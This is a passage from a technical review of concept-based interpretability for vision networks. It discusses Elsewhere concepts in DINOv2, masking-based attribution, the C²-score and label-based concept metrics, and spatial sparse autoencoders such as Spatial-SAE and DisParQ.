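One remedy, already tried with prototype networks, is to limit the receptive field. In their 2026 study of the bird data, Saralajew and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 with a network in which the output at each position depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. The accuracy of a linear classifier that predicted species from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Much of the information about species in the original scores therefore probably came from outside such small patches. The restriction also lowered concept accuracy, from 95.8 to 90.4 per cent. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, concept accuracy was only 76.2 per cent, since many shapes and patterns don't fit into such a small area.

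Even then, the concepts often responded to the wrong patch. The researchers checked whether each concept's strongest response fell near the matching body part. With species-level labels, it did for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The species determines all of these labels, and the head is especially useful for recognising it. Labels for individual images gave a more balanced result, with 59 per cent for the head and 46 per cent for the body. A small receptive field limits how much of the image a concept can respond to, but the training labels influence which part it responds to.

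Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the relevant body part in images given to a concept embedding model. The concept's score fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, and a user who read only the concept scores would have little idea why.

### Elsewhere concepts in DINOv2

All these tests start from a named concept and ask whether the model uses the matching pixels. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, started from the network instead. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, using a dictionary of 32,000 concepts from the archetypal sparse autoencoder described earlier. At most about eight concepts are active per token, and together they reproduce over 88 per cent of the variation in the activations. (The paper also proposes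 a new account of how activations are organised, the Minkowski representation hypothesis.)

To find which concepts matter for ImageNet classes, the researchers used a linear classifier on top of DINOv2 and multiplied each concept's average amount by its weight, as in ICE. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three concepts was active across much of the image but not on the animal. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts.

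An ordinary background concept, such as grass, would also be active around a rabbit, but only an Elsewhere concept stops being active if the rabbit is removed. Fel and colleagues summarise its meaning as "not the object, but the object exists".

This is possible because every attention layer of a transformer lets each token take in information from the others. By the last layers, the token for a patch of grass can record that there is a rabbit in the picture. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives direct evidence of this mixing in a transformer trained to count objects. The researchers took an object's activation from an image containing only that object and inserted it at the object's position in an image that also contained a second object. When they did this in the middle layers, the network's answer changed from 2 to 1. The second object was still in the picture, so the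 inserted token must have carried information about the rest of its original image.

It is less clear why Elsewhere concepts would be useful. Fel and colleagues note that the classifier averages the patch tokens, and suggest, without testing it, that spreading the evidence over many of them helps when the object is partly hidden. Averaging may also explain part of their high ranking, because a concept that is weakly active on 200 patches can contribute more than one that is strongly active on 20. Such a concept still contributes to the logit, but it needn't be an especially distinctive sign of the class.

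### What masking reveals

The researchers used a method called RISE to find out which pixels an Elsewhere concept depends on. RISE hides random parts of the image, runs what remains through the network, and records how active the concept is. Fel and colleagues repeated this 8,000 times per explanation. Each pixel then gets a score:

score of a pixel = average activation of the concept over all runs in which that pixel was visible

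Here is an invented example with only two regions, each hidden half of the time:

| Visible regions | Activation of the concept |
|---|---|
| Rabbit and grass | 10 |
| Rabbit only | 8 |
| Grass only | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |

The rabbit was visible in the first two cases, so its score is (10 + 8) ÷ 2 = 9. The grass was visible in the first and third, so its score is (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5. A region with no influence would get the overall average, 4.5, so the grass hardly matters. The concept can be active even with the grass hidden, because the blanked-out positions still have tokens.

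The activation map for the original picture instead highlights the grass, because the concept is active at the positions of the grass and inactive at those of the rabbit. Both maps are accurate. The activation map shows where the network stores the information, and the masking map shows which part of the picture that information came from.

If a concept depends on the rabbit but is active on the grass around it, it should also be active on the tarmac around a rabbit in a car park. A reader who sees only the activation map would probably conclude instead that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass, which is plausible because classifiers often do rely on backgrounds. The reader might then predict that the classifier will fail on the rabbit in the car park, and collect photographs of rabbits in unusual places to retrain it.

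Automatic methods can make the same mistake. ConceptScope, the bias-finding method described earlier, tests a concept partly by hiding the area where it is active. For an Elsewhere concept, this would hide the grass and leave the rabbit, so the match with the class name would stay high. ConceptScope would then probably classify the concept as context and might report it as a bias.

### Borders and tokens without a position

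Fel and colleagues also looked at segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel to an object. The 50 most important concepts for this task were all active along outlines, such as those of ears, towers or a sea urchin's spines. The directions of the most important concepts were also more similar to each other than those of randomly chosen concepts, so DINOv2 seems to represent borders in a specialised part of its activation space.

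Unlike Elsewhere concepts, border concepts are active on or next to what they describe, but they don't fit the idea of a concept as an object part either. An outline is narrow but can run around the whole object, and a crop may not show whether an edge is the outline of an animal or a stripe on its fur. If border concepts distinguish the two, they probably depend on a wider area than where they are active, which masking maps could test.

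Some concepts have no position in the image. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes earlier findings that large vision transformers use some patch tokens, often in plain background areas, to store information about the whole image. These tokens lose much of the detail about their own patch. Developers have since added registers, extra tokens that don't belong to any patch and can hold such information instead. The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied represents each image with 256 patch tokens, four registers and a cls token that summarises the image.

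The researchers averaged each concept's activation at every token over 1.4 million images. Hundreds of concepts were active only on registers, and just one was active only on the cls token. Judging by the images that activated them most, the register-only concepts represent properties such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. An activation map over the image can't show these concepts, and a dictionary trained only on patch tokens would miss them.

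The count shows that registers have many directions of their own, but it does not show that lighting or blur is represented only in registers. Patch tokens might encode the same property along a different direction, which the dictionary would list as a separate concept. A concept without a position also does not necessarily require the whole image, since a small crop of a blurred photograph is blurred too.

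The descriptions of these concepts are also based on looking at examples, although they would be easy to test. If a concept represents motion blur, adding blur to a sharp photograph should activate it. Fel and colleagues ran a similar test on concepts used to estimate depth. They altered images in five ways, including blurring them and distorting their perspective, and found groups of concepts that responded mainly to perspective, shadows or changes in texture.

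### A requirement for labels and a fact about transformers

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* treats dependence on the surroundings as a defect, while *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes concepts that are active outside the object as part of how a transformer works. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A locality test compares the pixels a concept depends on with those it should depend on, whereas an Elsewhere concept shows that the pixels a concept depends on can differ from the positions where it is active.

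| Concept | Where it is active | Which pixels it depends on | Would pass a masking test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tail colour" predicted from the head | Possibly on the tail | Head | No |
| Elsewhere concept for a rabbit, if named "rabbit present" | Around the rabbit | Mainly the rabbit | Probably |

So an Elsewhere concept could meet the 2024 paper's standard even though its activation map looks wrong. Concepts with plausible maps may also depend on the wrong pixels.

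The standard makes sense for labelled concepts, since users may need to correct their scores. The 2024 paper counts the whole image as the local region of a global concept, but every model then passes automatically, so the test is uninformative for global concepts. An unnamed concept has no correct region to compare with, so the researcher first has to find out which pixels it depends on.

Newer bottleneck models are trained to base each concept on the right region of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) aims to derive each concept from highly relevant parts of the image. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) train their model to be active inside outlines of the relevant regions. They acknowledge that this isn't enough, because a token inside an outline may contain information from elsewhere. They therefore also hide the region during training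 and require the concept's score to fall by more than when they hide a similar-sized part of the same object.

On six data sets, the model's strongest evidence fell in the right region 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points more often than that of the best of twelve earlier models. With concept labels and outlines for only 5 per cent of the training images, the lead was still 3.4 to 29.3 points. This comparison measures where the evidence appears, so an Elsewhere concept would score poorly even if it depended entirely on the right object. The test with hidden regions is a better way to show dependence.

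### How common such concepts are

The evidence for Elsewhere concepts is mostly qualitative. Fel and colleagues show masking maps for a few animals and report that the pattern recurs across a wide range of classes, but they don't count how many of the 32,000 concepts behave this way. They call it a fundamental strategy of vision transformers, which is a broad claim to base on examples from one model.

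In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) give a first estimate for a broader group of concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a CLIP vision transformer and traced concepts back to the input with an attribution method adapted to attention. One concept, which they call "despair", was most active on a patch of floor but depended on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. To check the attributions, they started with a blank image and added patches in order of attributed importance. The concepts' activations recovered faster this way than when they first added the patches where the concept was most active.

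The researchers then checked the first 100 concepts in each layer by hand for ones whose most active patches didn't match the patches they depended on. Such concepts were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone puts that figure between roughly 7 and 21 per cent. The researchers also admit that their judgements were subjective.

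Ro and colleagues developed an automatic score based on two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch. The score is the distance a concept's activation moves relative to the image content, divided by the diagonal of the area the crops share. If the crops share 15 by 15 patches, the diagonal is 21.2, so a concept whose activation jumps by five patches scores 5 ÷ 21.2 = 0.24. A concept that stays on the same content scores 0.

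In three CLIP models, 15 to 32 per cent of concepts scored above thresholds that the researchers set separately for each model. Removing all these concepts slightly improved the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers trained on the remaining activations. The removed concepts therefore seem to be a different group from the Elsewhere concepts, which ranked among the most important for their classes. The score would probably miss an Elsewhere concept anyway. If the concept covers the whole background, a small shift of the crop leaves it in nearly the same place.

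A direct count would need photographs with the objects outlined. Researchers could run each photograph through the network three times: unchanged, with the object replaced by plausible background, and with an equally large piece of background replaced instead. An Elsewhere concept would activate little on the object, but would weaken much more when the object was replaced than when the piece of background was. Each run gives the amounts of all 32,000 concepts, so 50,000 photographs would take 150,000 runs. RISE, which needs 8,000 runs per photograph, would take 400 million.

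## Judging concepts with and without human labels (2025 to 2026)

A test can assume that a network's concepts match human ones even when the method being tested does not. If researchers score concepts by their overlap with labelled object parts, a network scores lower for every concept that nobody labelled. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore paired FaCT with a score that uses no human labels. Other groups still use labels, because a concept can be consistent and still mean nothing to people.

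### Scoring concepts by labelled parts

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, wanted a more objective test than hand-picked example images. They tested prototype networks on the CUB bird photographs, in which annotators marked the positions of 15 body parts. For each test image of a prototype's class, they drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point where the prototype was most active. A prototype counts as consistent if the same part, such as the beak, is inside the box in at least 80 per cent of these images. A network's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent.

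ProtoPNet scored 15.1 to 31.6 per cent, depending on the base network, so most of its prototypes didn't stay on one body part. Later researchers adopted the measure. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports scores 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than those of earlier networks, across four base networks.

All three assumptions are built into this score. The box always covers about 10 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. The test uses images of a single class and accepts only parts on the annotators' list. Suppose a prototype represents grey plumage, and its strongest activation falls on the wing in 40 per cent of images, the back in 35 per cent and the breast in 25 per cent. If each box contains just one of these parts, the prototype fails, even though it detected grey plumage every time.

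The same study contains evidence against class-specific training. Huang and colleagues noticed that a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing must not activate on the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. They changed the last layer so that a prototype no longer affects the logits of other classes. With ResNet-34, the average number of similar prototypes in other classes rose from 3.9 to 8.5, and the consistency score rose from 52.9 to 67.5 per cent. Each prototype still belonged to one class, but it no longer had to differ so much from the prototypes of other classes.

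### Concepts that the labels miss

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's concepts with PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with outlined object parts. One concept was consistently active on ships' masts, which the annotators hadn't outlined. Others were active on grass and helmets, which aren't parts of the labelled objects. All three would count as inconsistent under a score based on these outlines.

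Labels can also divide an object differently than the network does. FaCT had a concept for the windows of a minivan, but the annotations had no separate label for windows. Suppose the annotators outlined the minivan's whole body as one part, and the windows make up a fifth of it. A concept that covers exactly the windows would have an overlap score of 0.2.

The mast counts as an error if a test requires a label for every concept, but not if it requires a concept for every label. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used the second approach for two of its measures. Its model has a dictionary of 8,192 concepts for CLIP's patch tokens. For each labelled part in each PartImageNet photograph, the researchers found the concept with the highest overlap, which averaged 44.3 per cent. When they required the same concept to match a part in every photograph, the average fell to 15.3 per cent.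 This stricter measure also gives zero for images where the concept is active but the part is absent.

These two measures show how well the dictionary covers the labelled parts, but not the quality of its other concepts. A third measure, impurity, rises when a concept's activation spreads over several labels, so it would penalise a fur concept that activates on an animal's head, body and legs.

### How the C²-score works

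The C²-score of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues replaces the outlines with features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. A second network, LoftUp, enlarges DINOv2's coarse grid of features so that every pixel has its own vector. The researchers subtract the average vector of the whole data set because LoftUp's vectors would otherwise be similar even in unrelated pictures.

The next step uses the concept's attribution map, scaled so that its values add up to 1. For each image I, the map gives a weighted average of the pixel vectors:

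e(I) = sum over pixels of attribution × DINOv2 vector

If 90 per cent of the attribution falls on a wheel and 10 per cent on the road, e(I) is mostly a description of the wheel. The score then compares these averages between images:

consistency = sum over all pairs I ≠ J of s(I) × s(J) × cosine similarity of e(I) and e(J)

Here s(I) is the image's share of the concept's total activation, so strongly activating images count more. Suppose three images have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The similarity is 0.8 between the first two, 0.6 between the first and third, and 0.5 between the last two. The sum includes each pair in both orders:

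2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.42

Because the formula never compares an image with itself, even three identical averages would reach only 0.62. The limit is 0.9 for ten equally active images and close to 1 for hundreds. In practice, the researchers use the top 5 per cent of a concept's activating images, with a minimum of ten if the concept has that many.

Finally, they average the consistency of all concepts and subtract that of a random concept, which has a random attribution map on every image.

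### Why the random baseline matters

Random concepts had a consistency of 0.0005 over all of ImageNet's classes, but averaged 0.40 within a single class. Random regions of two basketball photographs are likely to show players or a court, so DINOv2's features for them are similar. Without a correction, a method that evaluates each concept only on its own class would gain about 0.4 even if its concepts were random.

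Subtracting the baseline removes this advantage, but it may overcorrect. A perfect shared concept can score nearly 1, while a perfect concept tested within one class can score at most about 0.6. An alternative is to divide the improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement possible. Two invented concepts show that this can reverse the order:

| Concept | Consistency | Baseline | C²-score | Share of possible improvement |
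|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Class-specific | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50% |

### FaCT's results and the user ratings

In the last block of a B-cos ResNet-50, single channels had an average C²-score of 0.09, while FaCT's concepts averaged 0.37. On the bird photographs, with a smaller network, the last block's score was 0.32 for channels and 0.58 for FaCT's concepts. Both comparisons are fair because each uses channels and concepts from the same network.

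FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than those of CRAFT and CRP, according to a plot of the scores. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers applied CRAFT and CRP to a standard ResNet-50 instead of the B-cos version, and each method had its own kind of map. CRAFT's maps were enlarged grids of concept amounts. If such a map for a wheel also covers some road and bodywork, the score falls even if the concept is consistent. Running CRAFT on the B-cos network and tracing its concepts with B-cos attributions would show how much of the difference comes from the concepts.

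The researchers checked the score against human judgement using the ratings from FaCT's user study. For each of the 38 participants, they correlated the ratings of late-layer concepts with the concepts' consistency scores. All 38 correlations were positive, and 33 were at least moderate (above 0.4), including 20 that were strong (above 0.7).

This is good evidence that the score reflects what people find interpretable in that layer. However, each participant probably rated only about 20 late-layer concepts, so the individual correlations are imprecise. The check also covered only one network and left out early layers, where simple patterns such as curves are more common. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a study designed to test the score could reveal more.

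### What DINOv2 counts as similar

The C²-score doesn't need a fixed list of parts, but it depends on which things DINOv2 represents similarly. A concept for the colour yellow might be active on buses and lemons. If DINOv2's features mainly reflect the kind of object, this concept would get a low score even though it consistently picks out yellow things.

The opposite error is also possible. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found that DINOv2's background tokens can contain information about an object elsewhere in the picture. A concept that highlights grass in one rabbit photograph and tarmac in another might therefore seem consistent because the tokens for both regions contain information about a rabbit. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave DINOv2's limits as an open question. One way to investigate them would be to score artificial concepts that are consistent by design, such as "all yellow pixels".

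A method can also use a model similar to the one that scores it. CFM has a C²-score of 0.465, compared with about 0.30 for two earlier methods. But Wittenmayer and colleagues first smooth CLIP's features so that patches DINO represents similarly become more alike, and the C²-score uses DINO's successor, DINOv2. This could account for some of CFM's lead, although probably not all of it, since CFM also did better on the measures based on human labels.

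The two kinds of measure gave different results for larger dictionaries. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 16,000 concepts lowered CFM's C²-score from 0.488 to 0.418, while the best overlap with labelled parts stayed between 43.9 and 44.6 per cent. One likely reason is that the C²-score averages over all concepts, so additional poor ones lower it, whereas the overlap measure uses only the best match for each part.

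### Checking named concepts against labels

The case for labels is strongest when an explanation names its concepts. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it isn't very helpful to learn that hooves were important for recognising a cow if no hooves are visible. They tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models on the CUB bird dataset, using 112 named attributes. These models learn concept directions from labelled images, much as TCAV does, and classify images from the resulting concept scores.

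The concept existence metric checks whether the most important concepts for a prediction are present in the image, according to the labels. A concept's importance is its score times its weight for the predicted class. The top concept was present in 49.3 per cent of all test images, and in 55.4 per cent of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

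Some of these apparent errors could be valid explanations, because concept scores and weights can both be negative. If "white throat" has a score of −2 and a weight of −1.5, it adds 3 to the logit because the bird does *not* have a white throat, but the metric would count this as a mistake. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their scores alone, the top one was present in 84.3 per cent of all images, so the concept scores were much better than the main result suggests. But a user who reads only "white throat" in an explanation would still be misled.

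The concept location metric checks whether the centre of the right body part lies in the most active area of the concept's map. The results for the top concept were only slightly better than chance:

| Share of the image searched | Part centre found | Expected for a random area |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

This is strong evidence against using these maps to locate a named part, but weaker evidence about what the concepts depend on, because the maps are activation maps, not attribution maps.

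A third metric uses cosine similarity to compare each concept's weights for the 200 species with the human labels for those species. For "black eye colour", the similarity was −0.63. The ideal value of 1 is misleading, because weights that produce the same probabilities can have different similarities. If the labels for two species are (1, 0), weights of (1, −1), (2, 0) and (0, −2) all give the same probabilities, since only the difference between the logits matters. Their similarities to the labels are 0.71, 1 and 0. A low value may therefore reflect an arbitrary feature of the weights.

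Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not measures of how useful an explanation is. Someone would have to name any unnamed concepts before applying the metrics to them.

### Matching discovered concepts to labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested sparse autoencoders whose learned concepts had no names. They argue that human evaluation is the gold standard and existing annotations are a practical substitute. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) similarly calls agreement with such annotations an "implicit, large-scale human evaluation". Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, also compare concepts with labelled image regions.

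Klotz and colleagues treat each concept as simply on or off in an image and compare it with each label using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the concept's active images that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled images in which the concept is active. Because an autoencoder may split an attribute across concepts, the method can combine up to three. Suppose ten birds have striped bellies. One concept is active on five of them and on no other birds, so its F1 is 0.67. Another is active on four of the remaining five and on one bird without stripes, so its F1 is 0.53. Together they are active on nine of the ten and on one bird without stripes, which gives an F1 of 0.90.

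Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by chance, so the researchers subtract the result of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. The random baseline in the C²-score has the same purpose.

A concept that matches a label may still respond to something that appears alongside the labelled object. One concept matched "sports ball", but all four of its top images were related to tennis, and one contained no ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues edited photographs with an image generator. They made 2,933 pairs of bird photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one image has one kind of object removed. If the concept represents the ball, removing the ball should deactivate it even when the tennis court remains.

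Their second score, TAPAScore, measures this:

TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Each change is 1 if the matched concepts switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. Suppose a spotted breast replaces a plain one in 100 photographs. The concepts for "spotted" switch on in 40 and off in 5, so their average change is 0.35. Those for "plain" switch on in 10 and off in 30, so their average change is −0.20. The score is the difference, 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55.

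The researchers also tested the scores on untrained autoencoders and random activations. TAPAScore fell to near zero in both cases, and the matching score fell clearly. The earlier MonoSemanticity score changed little. It is related to the C²-score because it measures how similar a concept's most activating images are, but it doesn't use attribution maps. Klotz and colleagues didn't test the C²-score, which should undergo the same check.

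On the bird collection, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew, up to 2,048 concepts, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice may not apply to dictionaries trained on ImageNet. The bird collection is much smaller, and they suspect that some of their larger dictionaries overfitted it. TAPAScore also fell less sharply with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

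Labels limit both scores, because TAPAScore can test only concepts that the first step has matched. For "orange upperparts", the matched concepts responded to birds with orange feathers, but the orange was often on the underside. These concepts may well represent "orange", which isn't on the attribute list. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched concepts represent backgrounds or simple patterns that are important in the network.

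### Stable, recognisable and used

These tests measure different properties, and a concept can have one without the others.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| C²-score | The concept highlights regions that DINOv2 represents similarly | Whether people recognise the pattern |
| Overlap with labels | The concept matches something people have named | Whether it depends on that thing or something that accompanies it |
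| Ratings by users | People see a common theme in the examples | Whether the concept depends on that theme |
| Edited photographs | The concept responds to a particular change in the image | Whether the change affects the classifier's decision through this concept |
| Removing the concept | The output depends on the concept | What the concept represents |

Only the last test directly shows that the network uses a concept. It can also reveal important concepts that no part label would match, such as the FaCT concepts that are active on every image.

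For the ship's mast, a high C²-score would show that the concept highlights similar regions, and people could confirm that those regions are masts. Painting the masts out of photographs would test whether the concept depends on them. If deleting the concept then lowered the logit for "schooner", that would be good evidence that the network uses masts to recognise schooners, even though PartImageNet has no label for them.

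## Assumptions put back into shared dictionaries (2026)

A dictionary learned from all classes, without crops or labels, still depends on assumptions, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. In October 2026, Mencattini and colleagues pointed out that sparse autoencoder training usually relies on the implicit assumption that the patches of an image are independent of each other. They replaced it with the assumption that concepts tend to extend over neighbouring patches. Two other methods from 2026 bring back object parts and human judgements of what counts as a good concept.

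### Patches in any order

A sparse autoencoder processes each patch token separately. If xᵢ is the activation of patch i and zᵢ its list of concept amounts, the loss for an image with p patches has one term per patch, containing that patch's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty:

loss = ℓ(x₁, z₁) + ℓ(x₂, z₂) + … + ℓ(xₚ, zₚ)

Shuffling the activations together with their concept amounts only reorders the terms, so the sum stays the same. The loss therefore can't distinguish a coherent layout from a random one. (This concerns the activations. The network itself would respond differently to a photograph with scrambled patches.)

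The same fact has a probabilistic interpretation, which the researchers adapted from earlier work on language models. If probability is proportional to e^(−loss), minimising the loss finds the most probable concept amounts. Penalties that add up over patches then correspond to probabilities that multiply, as they do for independent events, because e^(−a − b) = e^(−a) × e^(−b).

Real patches aren't independent, since an object or a lawn usually covers several of them. To test whether this dependence carries over to DINOv2's activations, Mencattini and colleagues predicted a patch's activation from its true neighbours and from equally many random patches of the same image. The true neighbours predicted it better. The random patches are a good control because they account for whatever the whole image has in common. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones at every depth of the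 network.

An autoencoder that ignores these relationships can still produce coherent maps, because two patches of grass with nearly identical activations will usually get similar concept amounts. But if "grass" and "green texture" fit a lawn about equally well, one patch may use the first direction and its neighbour the second, and the loss doesn't penalise the mismatch.

The researchers call the result fragmentation. Several directions share one concept, and an activation map has holes inside the object it should cover. They measured this by comparing how rapidly concept amounts and human-labelled regions vary across the patch grid. The most rapid variation made up more than four times as large a share of the total variation in ordinary autoencoders as in the labelled regions. Independence may not be the only cause, because when only a few concepts can be active per patch, a direction that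 mixes pieces of several concepts can reconstruct the activations better than one that represents a single concept.

### A smooth code and a local code

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's concept amounts into a smooth code s and a local code r. The smooth code is meant for things that extend over many patches, such as a wall, and the local code for departures from them, such as a thin pole in front of the wall. The loss has four parts:

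½ × squared reconstruction error

\+ λₛ × sum of smooth amounts + λᵣ × sum of local amounts

\+ ½μ × Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

\+ ½μ × (κ × Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²)

The sums of differences run over all pairs of neighbouring patches. The first two parts are those of an ordinary autoencoder, applied to two codes. TopK versions limit the number of active concepts instead of using the second part. The third part penalises differences between neighbouring smooth codes, while the fourth falls when neighbouring local codes differ. Without the κ term, training could lower the loss without limit by making the local amounts larger and more uneven. κ is a constant calculated from the grid, just large enough to keep the fourth part from becoming negative.

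For a single concept on a row of four patches, κ is 3.41. These are the two penalties before multiplying by ½μ:

| Amounts on the four patches | As smooth code | As local code |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.4 |

An ordinary autoencoder penalises two adjacent patches and two separate ones equally. Here, the smooth code penalises two adjacent patches less than two separate ones, while a single isolated patch incurs a smaller penalty in the local code than in the smooth code. Shuffling the patches now changes the loss because it changes which patches are neighbours.

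The encoder first estimates a patch's smooth code from up to 12 surrounding patches, without using the patch itself. The local code must then account for whatever this estimate misses.

### Known concepts and real photographs

To test whether the method finds the right concepts, the researchers created artificial activations from 256 known directions. Some concepts formed smooth regions on a 16 by 16 grid, and others formed small, uneven spots. They tested four types of autoencoder, each on 60 configurations with five random starting points. They report that the method recovered concepts better than an ordinary autoencoder in an average of 288 of the 300 runs per type. Two types improved in every run, while the type with the original sparsity penalty improved in about 86 per cent.

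However, the 288 wins mostly reflect a difference in the data the models received. Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the artificial activations separately, whereas the ordinary autoencoder received only their sum. In a related set of 159 configurations, a model given the separate parts but no spatial penalties beat the ordinary autoencoder in 98 to 99 per cent of cases. A fairer test of the penalties gives both models the separate parts. In that test, the penalties improved the match between learned and true activity in 91 per cent of configurations at the weakest of three strengths and in 79 per cent at the strongest.

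With DINOv2, the model has to find the separation itself. Mencattini and colleagues trained dictionaries of 3,072 directions on ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people had labelled every region. For each labelled class, they took the concept whose active patches best matched the labelled area and divided its F1 score by that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. For the TopK autoencoder, this normalised F1 rose from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent.

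They also measured region coherence, which compares the concept amounts of two patches in the same labelled region with those of two patches equally far apart but in different regions. It rose from 15.5 to 25.9, where 0 means the regions make no difference. Both measures improved for all four types of autoencoder, and also on a second collection, COCO-Stuff, without further tuning.

The penalties themselves seem to cause much of this. Adding them to a version whose encoder didn't use neighbouring patches raised normalised F1 in all 14 comparisons, by a median of 6.5 points. Letting the encoder use the neighbours added about 2 more points.

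The cost is a much worse reconstruction. With 16 active concepts per patch, the TopK version of Spatial-SAE reproduced 52.4 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70.4 per cent for the ordinary one. The results for other numbers of active concepts allow a comparison at equal reconstruction:

| TopK autoencoder | Active concepts per patch | Variation reproduced | Normalised F1 |
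|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| Spatial-SAE | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| Spatial-SAE | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0% |

When both reproduce 61.1 per cent, Spatial-SAE's lead shrinks to 3 points, and it needs eight times as many active concepts. The ordinary autoencoder never reached 60 per cent at any of the six limits tested, so changing the limit did not achieve what the penalties did. But an explanation based on Spatial-SAE leaves out nearly half the variation, and none of the tests measures how much a classifier's output would change if it ran on the reconstructions.

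### Concepts that are scattered

The researchers argue that most of the lost detail varies rapidly from patch to patch, where "concepts do not live". They base this conclusion on comparing concept amounts with human-labelled segments, which are mostly continuous regions. But a concept for a leopard's spots, lit windows in a tower block or birds scattered across the sky could vary rapidly and still matter to the network.

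Spatial-SAE can represent such concepts in its local code, but the TopK version reserves only 384 of its 3,072 directions and 2 of its 16 active concepts for that code. Mencattini and colleagues chose this split from seven options, mainly by its normalised F1, so human segments influenced how much room the model has for scattered concepts. The penalties also favour the smooth code more than they appear to in the formula, because in practice the researchers divide each penalty by the number of directions in its code. With this split, a unit of local penalty counts seven times as much as a unit of smooth penalty.

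The artificial data doesn't settle the question either. Its local concepts are spots around a single centre, not patterns spread over the image. One generator setting could have scattered the other concepts at random, but the experiments used only values that make them smooth.

One of the paper's results shows why smooth maps aren't enough. Raising the penalty strength from 0.01 to 0.1 increased region coherence in every comparison, by a median of 16 points, but lowered normalised F1 by a median of 43 points. The concept amounts became more uniform within regions but almost useless for identifying what the regions were.

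A direct test would use labels for scattered things. Researchers could add dots or small birds to photographs at random positions and check whether one concept detects them all. They could also remove the local code's concepts and measure the effect on a classifier, which would show whether the network depends on detail the segment labels don't cover.

### One part per place

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) designed *DisParQ* to find concepts that correspond to parts, such as wheels or wings, and that stay the same across classes. The method therefore keeps the shared dictionary but restores a form of compactness by assigning every position in the image to exactly one concept.

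The dictionary contains 1,024 concepts learned from DINOv2 without labels. For each image, the method selects at most 16 of them and divides a 32 by 32 grid among them. One of its training penalties encourages neighbouring positions to share a concept:

penalty for a pair = similarity weight × (1 − probability that both get the same concept)

Suppose one position has a 90 per cent probability of being "wheel" and a 10 per cent probability of being "door", while its neighbour's probabilities are 20 and 80 per cent. The probability that they match is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If their features are nearly identical, the weight is close to 1 and the penalty is about 0.74. If their features differ enough to reduce the weight to 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07. DisParQ therefore smooths less across visible boundaries, whereas Spatial-SAE gives every pair of neighbours the same weight.

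DisParQ assigns only one concept to each position, so it can't use concepts alone to describe a yellow wheel as both "yellow" and "wheel". It therefore adds an attribute, a code for how a region differs from the typical example of its concept. A small network reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the image from the concepts, their positions and their attributes alone. A linear classifier reached 83.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with this reconstruction, compared with 83.4 per cent with DINOv2's own summary.

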